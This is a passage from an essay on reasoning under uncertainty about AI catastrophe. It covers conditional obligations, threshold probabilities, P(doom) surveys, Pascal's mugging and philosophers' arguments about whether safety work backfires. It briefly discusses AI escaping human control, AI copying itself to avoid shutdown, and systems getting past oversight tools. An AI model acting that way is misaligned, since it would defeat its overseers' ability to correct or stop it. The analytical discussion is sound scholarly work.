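Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025), in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They compare a conditional to a bet that is called off if its condition isn't met, and they count an argument as valid only if people who accept its premises must accept its conclusion. The rescuers accept that the miners are in A or B, but they don't accept that the miners are in A, or that the miners are in B. So they can't treat each case as if they had accepted it and then combine the results. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger write that the proposal to reject modus ponens "has not garnered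 much support".

Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, rejects the conditional norms instead. Suppose the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and all ten miners survive. Andrić thinks they still acted wrongly and deserve blame, because they took an irresponsible risk with ten lives. So they ought not to block shaft A even if the miners are there. He suggests that we accept the conditional norms because we hear them as claims about what would turn out best. If the miners are in A, blocking A would turn out best, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to do it. This account fits how we naturally talk about a lucky gamble, but it doesn't explain the engineer's case, which Andrić leaves to other defenders of the subjective reading.

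Charlow (2011), in *What we know and what to do*, agrees with Kolodny and MacFarlane that we should reject modus ponens, but thinks this misses the real puzzle. He shows that the contradiction still arises without modus ponens if we assume that new information can rule out possibilities but can't change how the remaining ones rank. This assumption seems harmless, because if the best restaurant in Manhattan is in SoHo, it must also be the best restaurant in SoHo.

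Charlow's solution is to separate what is ideal from what gives people a reason to act. Saving all ten miners is ideal whatever the rescuers know. But it gives them a reason to block a shaft only if they know of an action that would achieve it, and they don't. They do know how to save at least nine, by leaving both shafts open. Taken strictly, this test is too cautious. Rescuers who were 95% sure that the miners were in shaft A still wouldn't know how to save all ten, so under this test they should leave both shafts open, even though blocking A would save 9.5 on average.

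Most people Charlow asked found it odd to state both conditional norms with "must" instead of "should" and then add that the rescuers may leave both shafts open. Campaigners who say we *must* act if a forecast is true may therefore leave listeners less room to hedge than those who say we *should*.

In a later paper, *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, Charlow (2022) reports "some agreement" that we can keep modus ponens despite the miners case. The philosophers disagree about which rule is at fault, but they agree that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open while they don't know where the miners are, and block the miners' shaft if they find out. None of these philosophers thinks the two conditional norms give ignorant rescuers a reason to guess.

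### A halt, a race and a hedge

An invented AI case, with made-up numbers, has the same structure. A government leads the world in AI and is weighing two forecasts, exactly one of which is true. According to the escape forecast, any superhuman system built in the next ten years will escape human control. According to the conquest forecast, people can control such systems, but a hostile dictatorship will use one to seize power permanently unless this government builds one first.

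The government can halt its own work and press other countries to do the same. It can race ahead, or it can hedge by moving more slowly, guarding its designs against theft and preparing to halt at short notice. The table gives the chance of avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

| What the government does | If the escape forecast is true | If the conquest forecast is true |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 90% | 30% |
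| Race | 15% | 90% |
| Hedge | 75% | 75% |

If the escape forecast is true, the government ought to halt. If the conquest forecast is true, it ought to race. It doesn't follow that it ought to do one or the other. Let *p* now be the government's credence in the escape forecast. The overall chances of avoiding catastrophe are:

Halt: 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 60*p*

Race: 15*p* + 90(1 − *p*) = 90 − 75*p*

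Hedge: 75

Halting does better than hedging only if *p* is above 0.75, and racing does better than hedging only if *p* is below 0.2. Suppose an official's credence in the escape forecast is 0.6. By her estimates, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 66% with a halt, 45% with a race and 75% with the hedge. She thinks the forecast is probably true and accepts that the government ought to halt if it is true, but she can still consistently advise against halting.

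Moderate policies aren't always wise. If the slower programme offered only a 50% chance whichever forecast was true, it would never be the best option, because halting would beat it whenever *p* was above one third and racing would beat it whenever *p* was below 0.53. People who recommend a middle course therefore have to argue that it would work tolerably well on each forecast. A slowdown that was too short to make the systems safe, but long enough for the dictatorship to catch up, wouldn't protect against either danger.

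The government might also try to learn which forecast is true before it chooses. If it succeeded, it could halt or race accordingly and have a 90% chance either way. For the official, that information would raise the chance by up to 15 percentage points, minus any reduction caused by the delay. In the mine, finding out where the miners are would save one more life.

### Which inferences are safe

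If people know that the forecast is true, they can conclude from the conditional that we ought to act. Kolodny and MacFarlane prove that modus ponens is reliable when its premises are known, because supposing something you already know doesn't change your information. Few people would claim to know that AI will cause a catastrophe. Those who merely think it likely may still be right to act, but they have to show that it is likely enough to justify acting, given what we could gain or lose with each option.

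Factual conclusions are safer than conclusions about what to do. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's example, the miners have a jackhammer if they are in shaft A and a blowtorch if they are in shaft B, so they have one or the other. The inference works because the miners' tools don't depend on what anybody knows. Similarly, if the escape forecast implies that AI systems will learn to copy themselves, and the conquest forecast implies that spies will steal the designs, the government can conclude that at least one of the two will happen.

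Claims about what is *likely* do depend on information, and Boylan's *Miners and modals* shows that a version of the miners puzzle arises for them too. Charlow retells an example by the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which somebody draws a marble from a bag and hides it. The bag held 40 big marbles, 30 of them red, and 60 small ones, 10 of them red. If the hidden marble is big, it is likely to be red. It isn't likely to be red, since only 40 of the 100 marbles are. But it doesn't follow that the marble isn't big. It would be the same mistake to argue that a catastrophe is likely if somebody builds a superhuman AI system, that a catastrophe isn't likely, and that therefore nobody will build one. Likewise, a sceptic can't conclude that the escape forecast is false from the premises that we ought to halt if it is true and that we ought not to halt.

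When both forecasts favour the same specific option, people can often choose it without deciding which forecast is true. If guarding the designs against theft improves the government's chances on both forecasts, it also improves its average chances, however likely it thinks each forecast is. But agreement on a general kind of action isn't enough. Muñoz and Spencer point out that the rescuers know they objectively ought to block a shaft, since that is true wherever the miners are. They still shouldn't do it, because they would have to pick a shaft without knowing where the miners are. Similarly, both forecasts in the AI case favour drastic action, but one favours halting and the other favours racing.

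As with the sick man and his doctor's fee, the choice also mustn't affect which supposition is true. Charlow describes a time when he would have preferred to smoke if he was going to get cancer, and also if he wasn't. It didn't follow that he should smoke, because smoking causes cancer. He thinks this is a harder case for modus ponens than the miners, and that the mistake is to divide the decision into those two suppositions. The argument that AI safety research is useless if a catastrophe is coming and unnecessary if it isn't makes the same mistake, because the research could affect whether the catastrophe happens.

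## When can the dispute over the forecast be set aside?

The council could stop arguing about the flood if it found something worth doing whether or not the flood comes. The American statistician Leonard Savage called the rule behind this the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election matters to the deal. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, then whether he would buy if he knew the Republican was, and decides that he would in both cases. So he should buy now, without waiting for the result or trying to predict it. Savage knew of almost no other decision-making principle that people accept so readily, but he admitted that people can "all too seldom" reach a decision with it.

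If the hospital has to replace its old basement generator anyway, and putting the new one on the roof costs no more, councillors who expect the flood and those who dismiss it can both vote for the roof. A rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might work the same way. People who fear extinction want the reports because they may contain early signs of it, and people who worry only about fraud or bad medical advice want them too.

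As with the sick man and his doctor, this reasoning fails if the action changes the probability of the premise. If dredging the river would cut the chance of a flood from 50% to 5%, refusing to spend £1 million on it is a terrible idea, even if refusing seems better whether or not the river floods. The councillors can repair the argument by supposing something that dredging can't alter, such as how much rain will fall. Dredging is worth the money only if the rain is heavy, so they have to ask how likely heavy rain is.

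### The threshold

Most precautions, like dredging, are worth paying for only if the forecast is true. People who disagree about the forecast can still agree on a precaution if their credences in the forecast are all above the *threshold probability*, the level above which the precaution is worth its cost.

Let *C* be the cost of the measure, *L* the loss if the premise is true and nobody acts, and *f* the fraction of that loss that the measure would avert. If the premise is true, the measure saves *fL*. If the premise is false, it saves nothing. People pay *C* either way. For someone whose credence in the premise is *p*, the average gain is therefore

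*pfL* − *C*

which is above zero only if

*p* > *C*/(*fL*)

Suppose the measure costs 1, the loss would be 1,000, and the measure would avert a tenth of that loss. The threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%.

| Credence in the premise | Average loss averted | Cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 1 | 19 |

Someone who gives the forecast a 2% chance and someone who gives it 20% should both support the measure, so they can set aside their dispute over the forecast until they face a different vote. Someone who gives it 0.1% can't set the dispute aside, because they may be right to vote against the measure even if they fully accept that it would be right if the forecast were true.

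The agreement covers only this measure. A stricter version might cost 10 and avert a fifth of the loss. Its threshold would be 5%, but choosing it over the cheap version means paying 9 more to avert another 100, which is worthwhile only for people above 9%. Someone at 6% would think the stricter version worth its cost and still prefer the cheap one. The people at 2% and 20% would now choose different versions, so their dispute about the forecast matters again.

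They may also disagree about *f*, the share of the loss that the measure would avert. People who think a catastrophe is likely often think so because they believe very little can stop it. If the person who puts the probability at 20% expects the measure to avert only 0.4% of the loss, their threshold for supporting it is 25%, so they should oppose it, while the less worried person at 2% supports it.

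If a measure also does an amount of good *B* whatever happens, the threshold falls to (*C* − *B*)/(*fL*). Once *B* is as large as *C*, the threshold is zero and the sure-thing principle applies. But *C* must include everything people give up. A halt to AI development would delay any cures AI might bring, which is why Bostrom has calculated how high the risk would have to be to justify a delay.

### How far apart people are

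Estimates of P(doom) vary so much that a threshold of 1% would unite some people and leave others out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several figures circulating in September 2026, and Shendruk (2026) listed others in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. For groups, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the answers of an audience at Harvard. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants included *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

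| Whose estimate | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | 40–60% (median answer) |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla | About 20% |
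| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% (median) |

These people were asked different questions. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, while the researchers' question set no date and included permanent disempowerment. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to the researchers' question, which may have pushed the answers up.

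Every estimate in the table except the typical superforecaster's is above 1%, but answers varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter of its superforecasters gave 1% or more, so the 1% threshold would have split both groups. Among the researchers in the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models, whose median answer was 10%. The models' answers can't settle the matter, because they probably reflected what people had written, including published survey results.

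### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it up with a smaller study to find out why people disagreed so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

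The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take more notice of AI risk.

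The concerned and sceptical groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, their forecasts were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

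The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. By that estimate, a government that waited until 2030 for the two sides to agree would find them still almost as far apart.

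*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* offers an explanation for this kind of deadlock: both sides predicted that AI wouldn't kill everyone this year, so when it doesn't, neither has a reason to change its mind. Other news can drive them further apart. If a new AI system finds hundreds of security flaws, one person concludes that AI is getting out of hand, and another that governments will finally take the danger seriously. The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't settle the matter. Somebody who expected doom by 2045 would have to reconsider in 2046. The sceptics in the study also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, even though theoretical arguments hadn't.

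With credences of 20% and 0.12%, the two groups could agree on very few measures like the one in the worked example. The concerned group should pay up to 20 to avert a tenth of the loss, and the sceptics no more than 0.12. Yet some sceptics sounded worried. One thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". This sceptic was assuming a much larger loss than the 1,000 in the example, or a much cheaper response. But the median sceptic's estimate was only about an eighth of that 1%.

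The study had only 22 participants. Staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, helped to find the concerned participants. The medians show how far apart two thoughtful groups can remain, but not how many people hold either view.

### Numbers that may be guesses

A threshold is useful only to people who can tell whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below it. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", and Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

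Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events and no reliable theory to work from. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics and from the many small asteroids that have already hit the Earth. The forecasters' record on other questions doesn't help much either. If one forecaster knew the true probability of everything, and another knew it too but never gave a figure below 1%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a standard scoring rule to be 95% sure of seeing the first do better. Yet the second forecaster would support every measure with a probability threshold just under 1%, including measures against dangers with a one-in-a-million chance.

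Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates, especially when the policy is costly or restricts people's freedom. The threshold formula partly supports them, since a costly policy needs a higher credence and therefore better grounds. But a government that declines to name a number and does nothing gets the same result as if it had judged the risk to be below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state owes people a justification for restricting them but not for leaving them alone. That is a view about legitimate government, and someone could hold it whatever the probability of catastrophe.

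In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. If a six-sided die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six (about 17%) and at most four in six (about 67%). Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. If a bet on the star is worth taking at any chance above 10%, you should take it whatever is on the hidden sides. If it is worth taking only above 80%, you should refuse. If the threshold is 50%, the right choice depends on the hidden sides, and you might pay to look at them.

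Two experts who both put P(doom) at 25% can differ in how much evidence they think they have. One may think the evidence gives 25% support to catastrophe and 75% to safety. The other may find 0.1% support for catastrophe, 0.3% for safety and no evidence either way for the remaining 99.6%. For the second expert, catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, which includes the undecided 99.6%. If a measure is justified only above a 1% chance of catastrophe, that range doesn't settle whether to take it, so research into the danger may be a better use of money than the measure itself. Lohn warns that when experts contradict one another, Belief and Plausibility aren't always the lower and upper limits of a probability.

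### Planning without an agreed forecast

Traditionally, people who plan ports, dams and drains agree on a climate forecast and then pick the best plan for it, which gives anyone who dislikes the plan a reason to attack the forecast. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) recommends reversing the order. In its "agree-on-decisions" approach, analysts test each proposed plan against a wide range of futures, before anyone agrees how likely those futures are, to find the conditions in which the plan would fail. Only then do the parties discuss whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about and whether changing the plan would help. The aim is a robust plan, which the World Bank (2022) describes as one that meets its objectives in many plausible futures and need not be the best for any single forecast.

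Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed one such method, called *robust decision making*. Robert Lempert of RAND, one of Kalra's co-authors, and his colleagues used it to study whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise the next time it upgraded them. Strengthening would waste money if the sea didn't rise that far during a facility's lifetime, and scientists disagreed about how likely an extreme rise was.

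Lempert's team tested the decision against many combinations of sea-level rise, storms, costs and facility lifetimes instead of first choosing a forecast. They identified the combinations in which strengthening a facility early would pay for itself, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough, given the science, to justify it. Only one of the four facilities deserved serious consideration for early strengthening. For the other three it cost too much, so people who disagreed about sea-level rise could set that dispute aside.

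The team returned to probability at the last step, when it compared the conditions with the science. It also had tide records and physical models to limit how far the sea might plausibly rise. In the AI debate, people dispute whether human extinction belongs on the list of plausible futures. If planners include it, any plan that allows it fails the test, but if they leave it out, precautions against it look wasteful. So whoever draws up the list may have decided most of the question before the testing starts.

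### When the loss is enormous

The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In the worked example, the threshold was 1% for a loss of 1,000. It falls to one in 100,000 for a loss of a million and one in 100 million for a loss of a billion. *Big bang, low bar* uses this relationship to answer the editors of *Nature*, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. The relationship is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, because investigating is usually cheap.

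US vice-president Dick Cheney went much further. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney heard in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. He replied that if there was a 1% chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

A 1% chance of a terrorist nuclear bomb justifies a great deal of effort, but less than a certainty would. In the worked example, someone at 1% should pay no more than 1 for the measure, while someone who treated the premise as certain would pay up to 100. Cheney's rule of treating a 1% chance as a certainty also leads to contradictions. If invading a country has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear attack and a 1% chance of provoking one, a government that followed the rule would have to treat both outcomes as certain.

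Critics saw the doctrine at work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. A forecast with a 1% chance of being true will usually be false, and a precaution that does little harm may still be sensible, so the absence of stockpiles doesn't by itself refute Cheney. But the war killed more than 100,000 people, and a fair calculation would have to include the deaths it risked in *C*.

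The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives a simple argument for this work. If the mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save on average over eight million lives, or 0.1% of everyone alive.

The reduction in risk is *p* multiplied by *f*, so the 0.1% figure already depends on the disputed value of *p*. Someone who puts the risk at 10% need only believe that the mathematicians could remove a hundredth of it, but the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, would have to believe that they could remove five-sixths, which is hard to credit. The sceptics could still support the institute for a far smaller effect, because eight billion lives are at stake. Removing 1% of a 0.12% risk would save 96,000 lives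 on average.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small chance by a vast loss can also justify absurd decisions. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* credits Yudkowsky with naming this problem *Pascal's mugging*. The name refers to the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward for believing might be infinite. In a typical version of the mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic tomorrow to save a million lives. You don't believe him, so he raises his offer to a billion lives, then to a trillion. Each offer is a thousand times larger than the last, but you don't find it a thousand times less believable. Eventually the average number of lives saved is so large that, by the threshold formula, you should hand over the wallet.

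One reply is that other far-fetched possibilities favor the opposite choice. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this objection to Pascal himself, since many religions promise heaven to their own believers, and there might be a god who punishes everyone except atheists. Similarly, some other stranger might save even more lives if you keep your wallet. This reply works when the evidence on each side is equally poor, but if the stakes are large enough, slightly better evidence on one side will decide the matter. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* therefore recommends some checks before anyone acts on a huge expected number. People should be confident of a minimum for the probability and a maximum for the impact, and they should look for rival hypotheses with similar stakes. The mugger's claim fails the first check because nothing he has said establishes a minimum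 probability.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, as people roughly do when they cross the road. But small risks add up. If a chemical plant had two million independent faults, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing an explosion, managers who followed this rule would ignore them all and face a 63% chance of an explosion.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it's hard to find a good place to stop trading probability for larger gains. Suppose you are certain to save a million lives, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten million instead. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again cuts the chance by a hundredth and multiplies the lives by ten. After a thousand such trades, you have about one chance in 23,000 of saving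 an unimaginable number of people, and further trades can make the chance as small as you like. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a tenfold gain for a tiny loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some philosophers accept the gamble because they find these alternatives worse. Others would rather refuse a trade, for instance because they think extra lives add almost no value beyond some number.

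Most people in the AI debate don't need to solve this paradox. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that risks of one in 10 or one in 100 have nothing to do with Pascal, and that even one in 1,000 can't be dismissed out of hand. It leaves open where the boundary lies, but suggests that one in ten billion might be beyond it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* bases the boundary on which probabilities people can reason about. It suggests that with practice they can cope with one in 10,000, but that at one in a billion they mostly confuse themselves. By either standard, the sceptics' 0.12% is an ordinary small risk, much larger than many that engineers guard against.

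The mugging becomes a serious worry when people multiply a tiny probability by the number of people who might ever live. If the future could contain a septillion beings, an action with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of saving them all would save a thousand lives on average. But nobody can say whether a particular action has that chance or a tenth of it, or whether it makes things worse.

A donor to AI safety research may lower the chance of extinction by only one in a billion. But if the research as a whole has a reasonable chance of working, that donor is making a tiny contribution to a larger effort, like a volunteer who carries one of the ten thousand sandbags in a town's flood wall.

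## If AI is granted to be a threat to humanity, does safety work follow?

The threshold formula assumes that a precaution would avert part of the loss, but some precautions increase the loss. If the council raises the bank and people then build houses behind it, a flood that tops the bank will drown more people. In two papers, philosophers grant that AI threatens humanity and ask whether safety work could backfire in a similar way.

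### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would still fall, but from higher up, and might die rather than break a few bones.

They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

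1. *Certain Failure*: we are sure that a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common Decency*: if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

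If failure is certain, safety measures can only postpone it. A later failure will involve more powerful AI (Comparison) and so leave the world worse off (Getting Worse). We therefore shouldn't take these measures (Common Decency).

Except for Certain Failure, the premises are only about what we should expect on average. If pillows and spikes are scattered below the cliff, the climber might survive a high fall or die in a low one. But the chalk is still a bad idea if higher falls do more damage on average.

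The argument applies only to safety measures that let developers go on to build more powerful AI. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, falls outside it because doing so doesn't make future scalpels more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists reject Certain Failure. They can't just say that safety measures will make disasters rarer, because that gives AI longer to grow before the first one. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger increases. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this:

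- *Bottlenecking*: every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch.
- *The perfection barrier*: safety has to be almost perfect, which takes very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random.
- *Equilibrium fluctuation*: even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the danger will sometimes pull ahead. If Superman and Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, Luthor needs to be ahead only once, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster.

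Mitigators accept that AI will fail but reject Getting Worse, because they hope to limit the harm when it does. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles, and that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it. Anyone can throw a rock into a pond, but cancelling the ripples would take extraordinary precision, and some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

Mitigation might also change when failures happen. Suppose the damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Cappelen and colleagues concede that although handles fixed to the cliff would let the climber get higher, she could also grab them on the way down and might land more softly.

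Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but think we should consider everything that follows it. Some say we would learn more from a bigger failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer by comparing safety measures to a climber's chalk, arguing that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for each later one. Other holists say AI's benefits would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a dangerous gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus.

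The remaining holists think some disasters will come whatever we do. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that we can't be sure an AI Armageddon is coming, since a superintelligent system might ignore us as we ignore ants. The loss of the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, which could bring the final disaster sooner.

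### Where the argument is weakest

The climber's fall from four feet ends her climb, but after an AI disaster, companies might fix the fault and carry on. The early disaster would then add to the later one instead of replacing it. Likewise, in the terrorist example, abandoning the village makes the first attack smaller but raises the total number of deaths from 430,000 to 432,000.

Cappelen and colleagues treat holism as a challenge to Comparison. But in their own example, saving the village makes the first attack bigger, as Comparison says. Getting Worse fails instead, because the size of the first disaster is a poor guide to how things will go overall. To defend Getting Worse, they would have to show that an early failure makes later ones less likely or less severe. They call it "somewhat naive" to hope that a large failure would end all climbing forever, yet withholding the chalk helps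 only if a smaller failure stops the climb or makes the rest of it safer.

Certain Failure also rules out in advance the main benefit people expect from safety work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually kill everyone, and that safety work would cut this to 18%. Without the work, an earlier AI disaster kills 10,000 people, but there is a chance *r* that it shocks governments into stopping in time. The risk of extinction without the work is then 20% × (1 − *r*), which is below 18% only if *r* is above 10%. The 10,000 deaths hardly change this figure when eight billion lives are at stake. But if extinction is certain even with the safety work, even a tiny chance that the early disaster would prevent it is enough to favour withholding the work.

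Safety work might still reduce the risk despite the three obstacles. Perfect safety may well be impossible, but cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% would cut the chance over a century from 63% to just under 10%.

Getting Worse also has a limit. Once a climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher can't make the fall worse. Likewise, once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, postponing the failure adds few deaths and gives everybody more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI might do something worse than kill us, such as torture us for eternity. People who fear extinction but think eternal torture is far-fetched therefore have a good reason to postpone the failure once AI is that powerful.

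The most obvious way to help the climber is to get her down. That won't work if she will fall whatever anyone does, but if she will fall only by climbing further, it is much better than withholding the chalk. On the LessWrong forum, a reader of *AI safety* objected that the main safety measure people argue for is to pause or halt AI development, which would stop the climb rather than help it continue. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence of their argument. Another reader, who works on methods for aligning AI with human goals, found the argument excellent but said that people were rushing ahead without any promising methods. If so, the climber might go higher even without chalk.

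### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with a simple argument from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destroying humanity here means causing extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

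Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of the two premises. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways to do this, which they call *survival stories*. AI never becomes extremely powerful in two of them, the plateau stories, while in the other two it does but doesn't destroy us.

| Survival story | Main difficulty | What to do if it is our best hope |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough | Little about extinction; work on smaller harms such as misinformation |
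| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | Governments doubt the danger, want the benefits and are racing one another | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment: AI's goals give it no reason to destroy us | AI will compete with people for resources and control | Research how to shape AI's goals; treat AI systems well and perhaps give them rights |
| Oversight: people can detect and disable any AI that means to destroy us | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Prevent accidents; build tools that catch and stop dangerous systems |

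Some of these difficulties would return even after an initial success. Suppose a company builds a superintelligent AI that cares only about space exploration, and it leaves Earth without harming us. The company has nothing to sell, so it goes back to work on an AI it can use. Oversight also has to keep working for a very long time. Even a 0.1% chance of destruction each year compounds to about 95% over 3,000 years.

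People who hope oversight will protect humanity should do all they can to prevent accidents, but the world may not be persuaded to ban AI unless accidents happen. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this conflict with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

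This is the doomed climber example with the missing step supplied, which is that losing the city would have led to a ban. They recommend *accident leveraging*, which means using an accident or near miss to push for a ban on dangerous research. They don't conclude that anyone should let the city burn, because a given accident might do very little to make a ban more likely.

The history of other technologies doesn't settle how well a disaster would restrain AI. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima held back nuclear power. But societies tolerate cars, which kill more than a million people a year, and air pollution, which kills about seven million, and no disaster has restrained a technology for a thousand years.

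### From four stories to P(doom)

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's prospects to tossing four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, a technical plateau saves us. If it lands tails, we toss the next coin, for a ban, and then if necessary the coins for alignment and oversight. AI destroys humanity only if all four land tails. Let *t*, *b*, *a* and *o* be the chances that a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight save us, each on the supposition that the stories before it have failed. Then:

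P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

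The strong optimist thinks each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, but their estimates of P(doom) differ by a factor of 6,561 because the differences multiply. People who disagree only moderately about each story can therefore reach very different estimates of P(doom).

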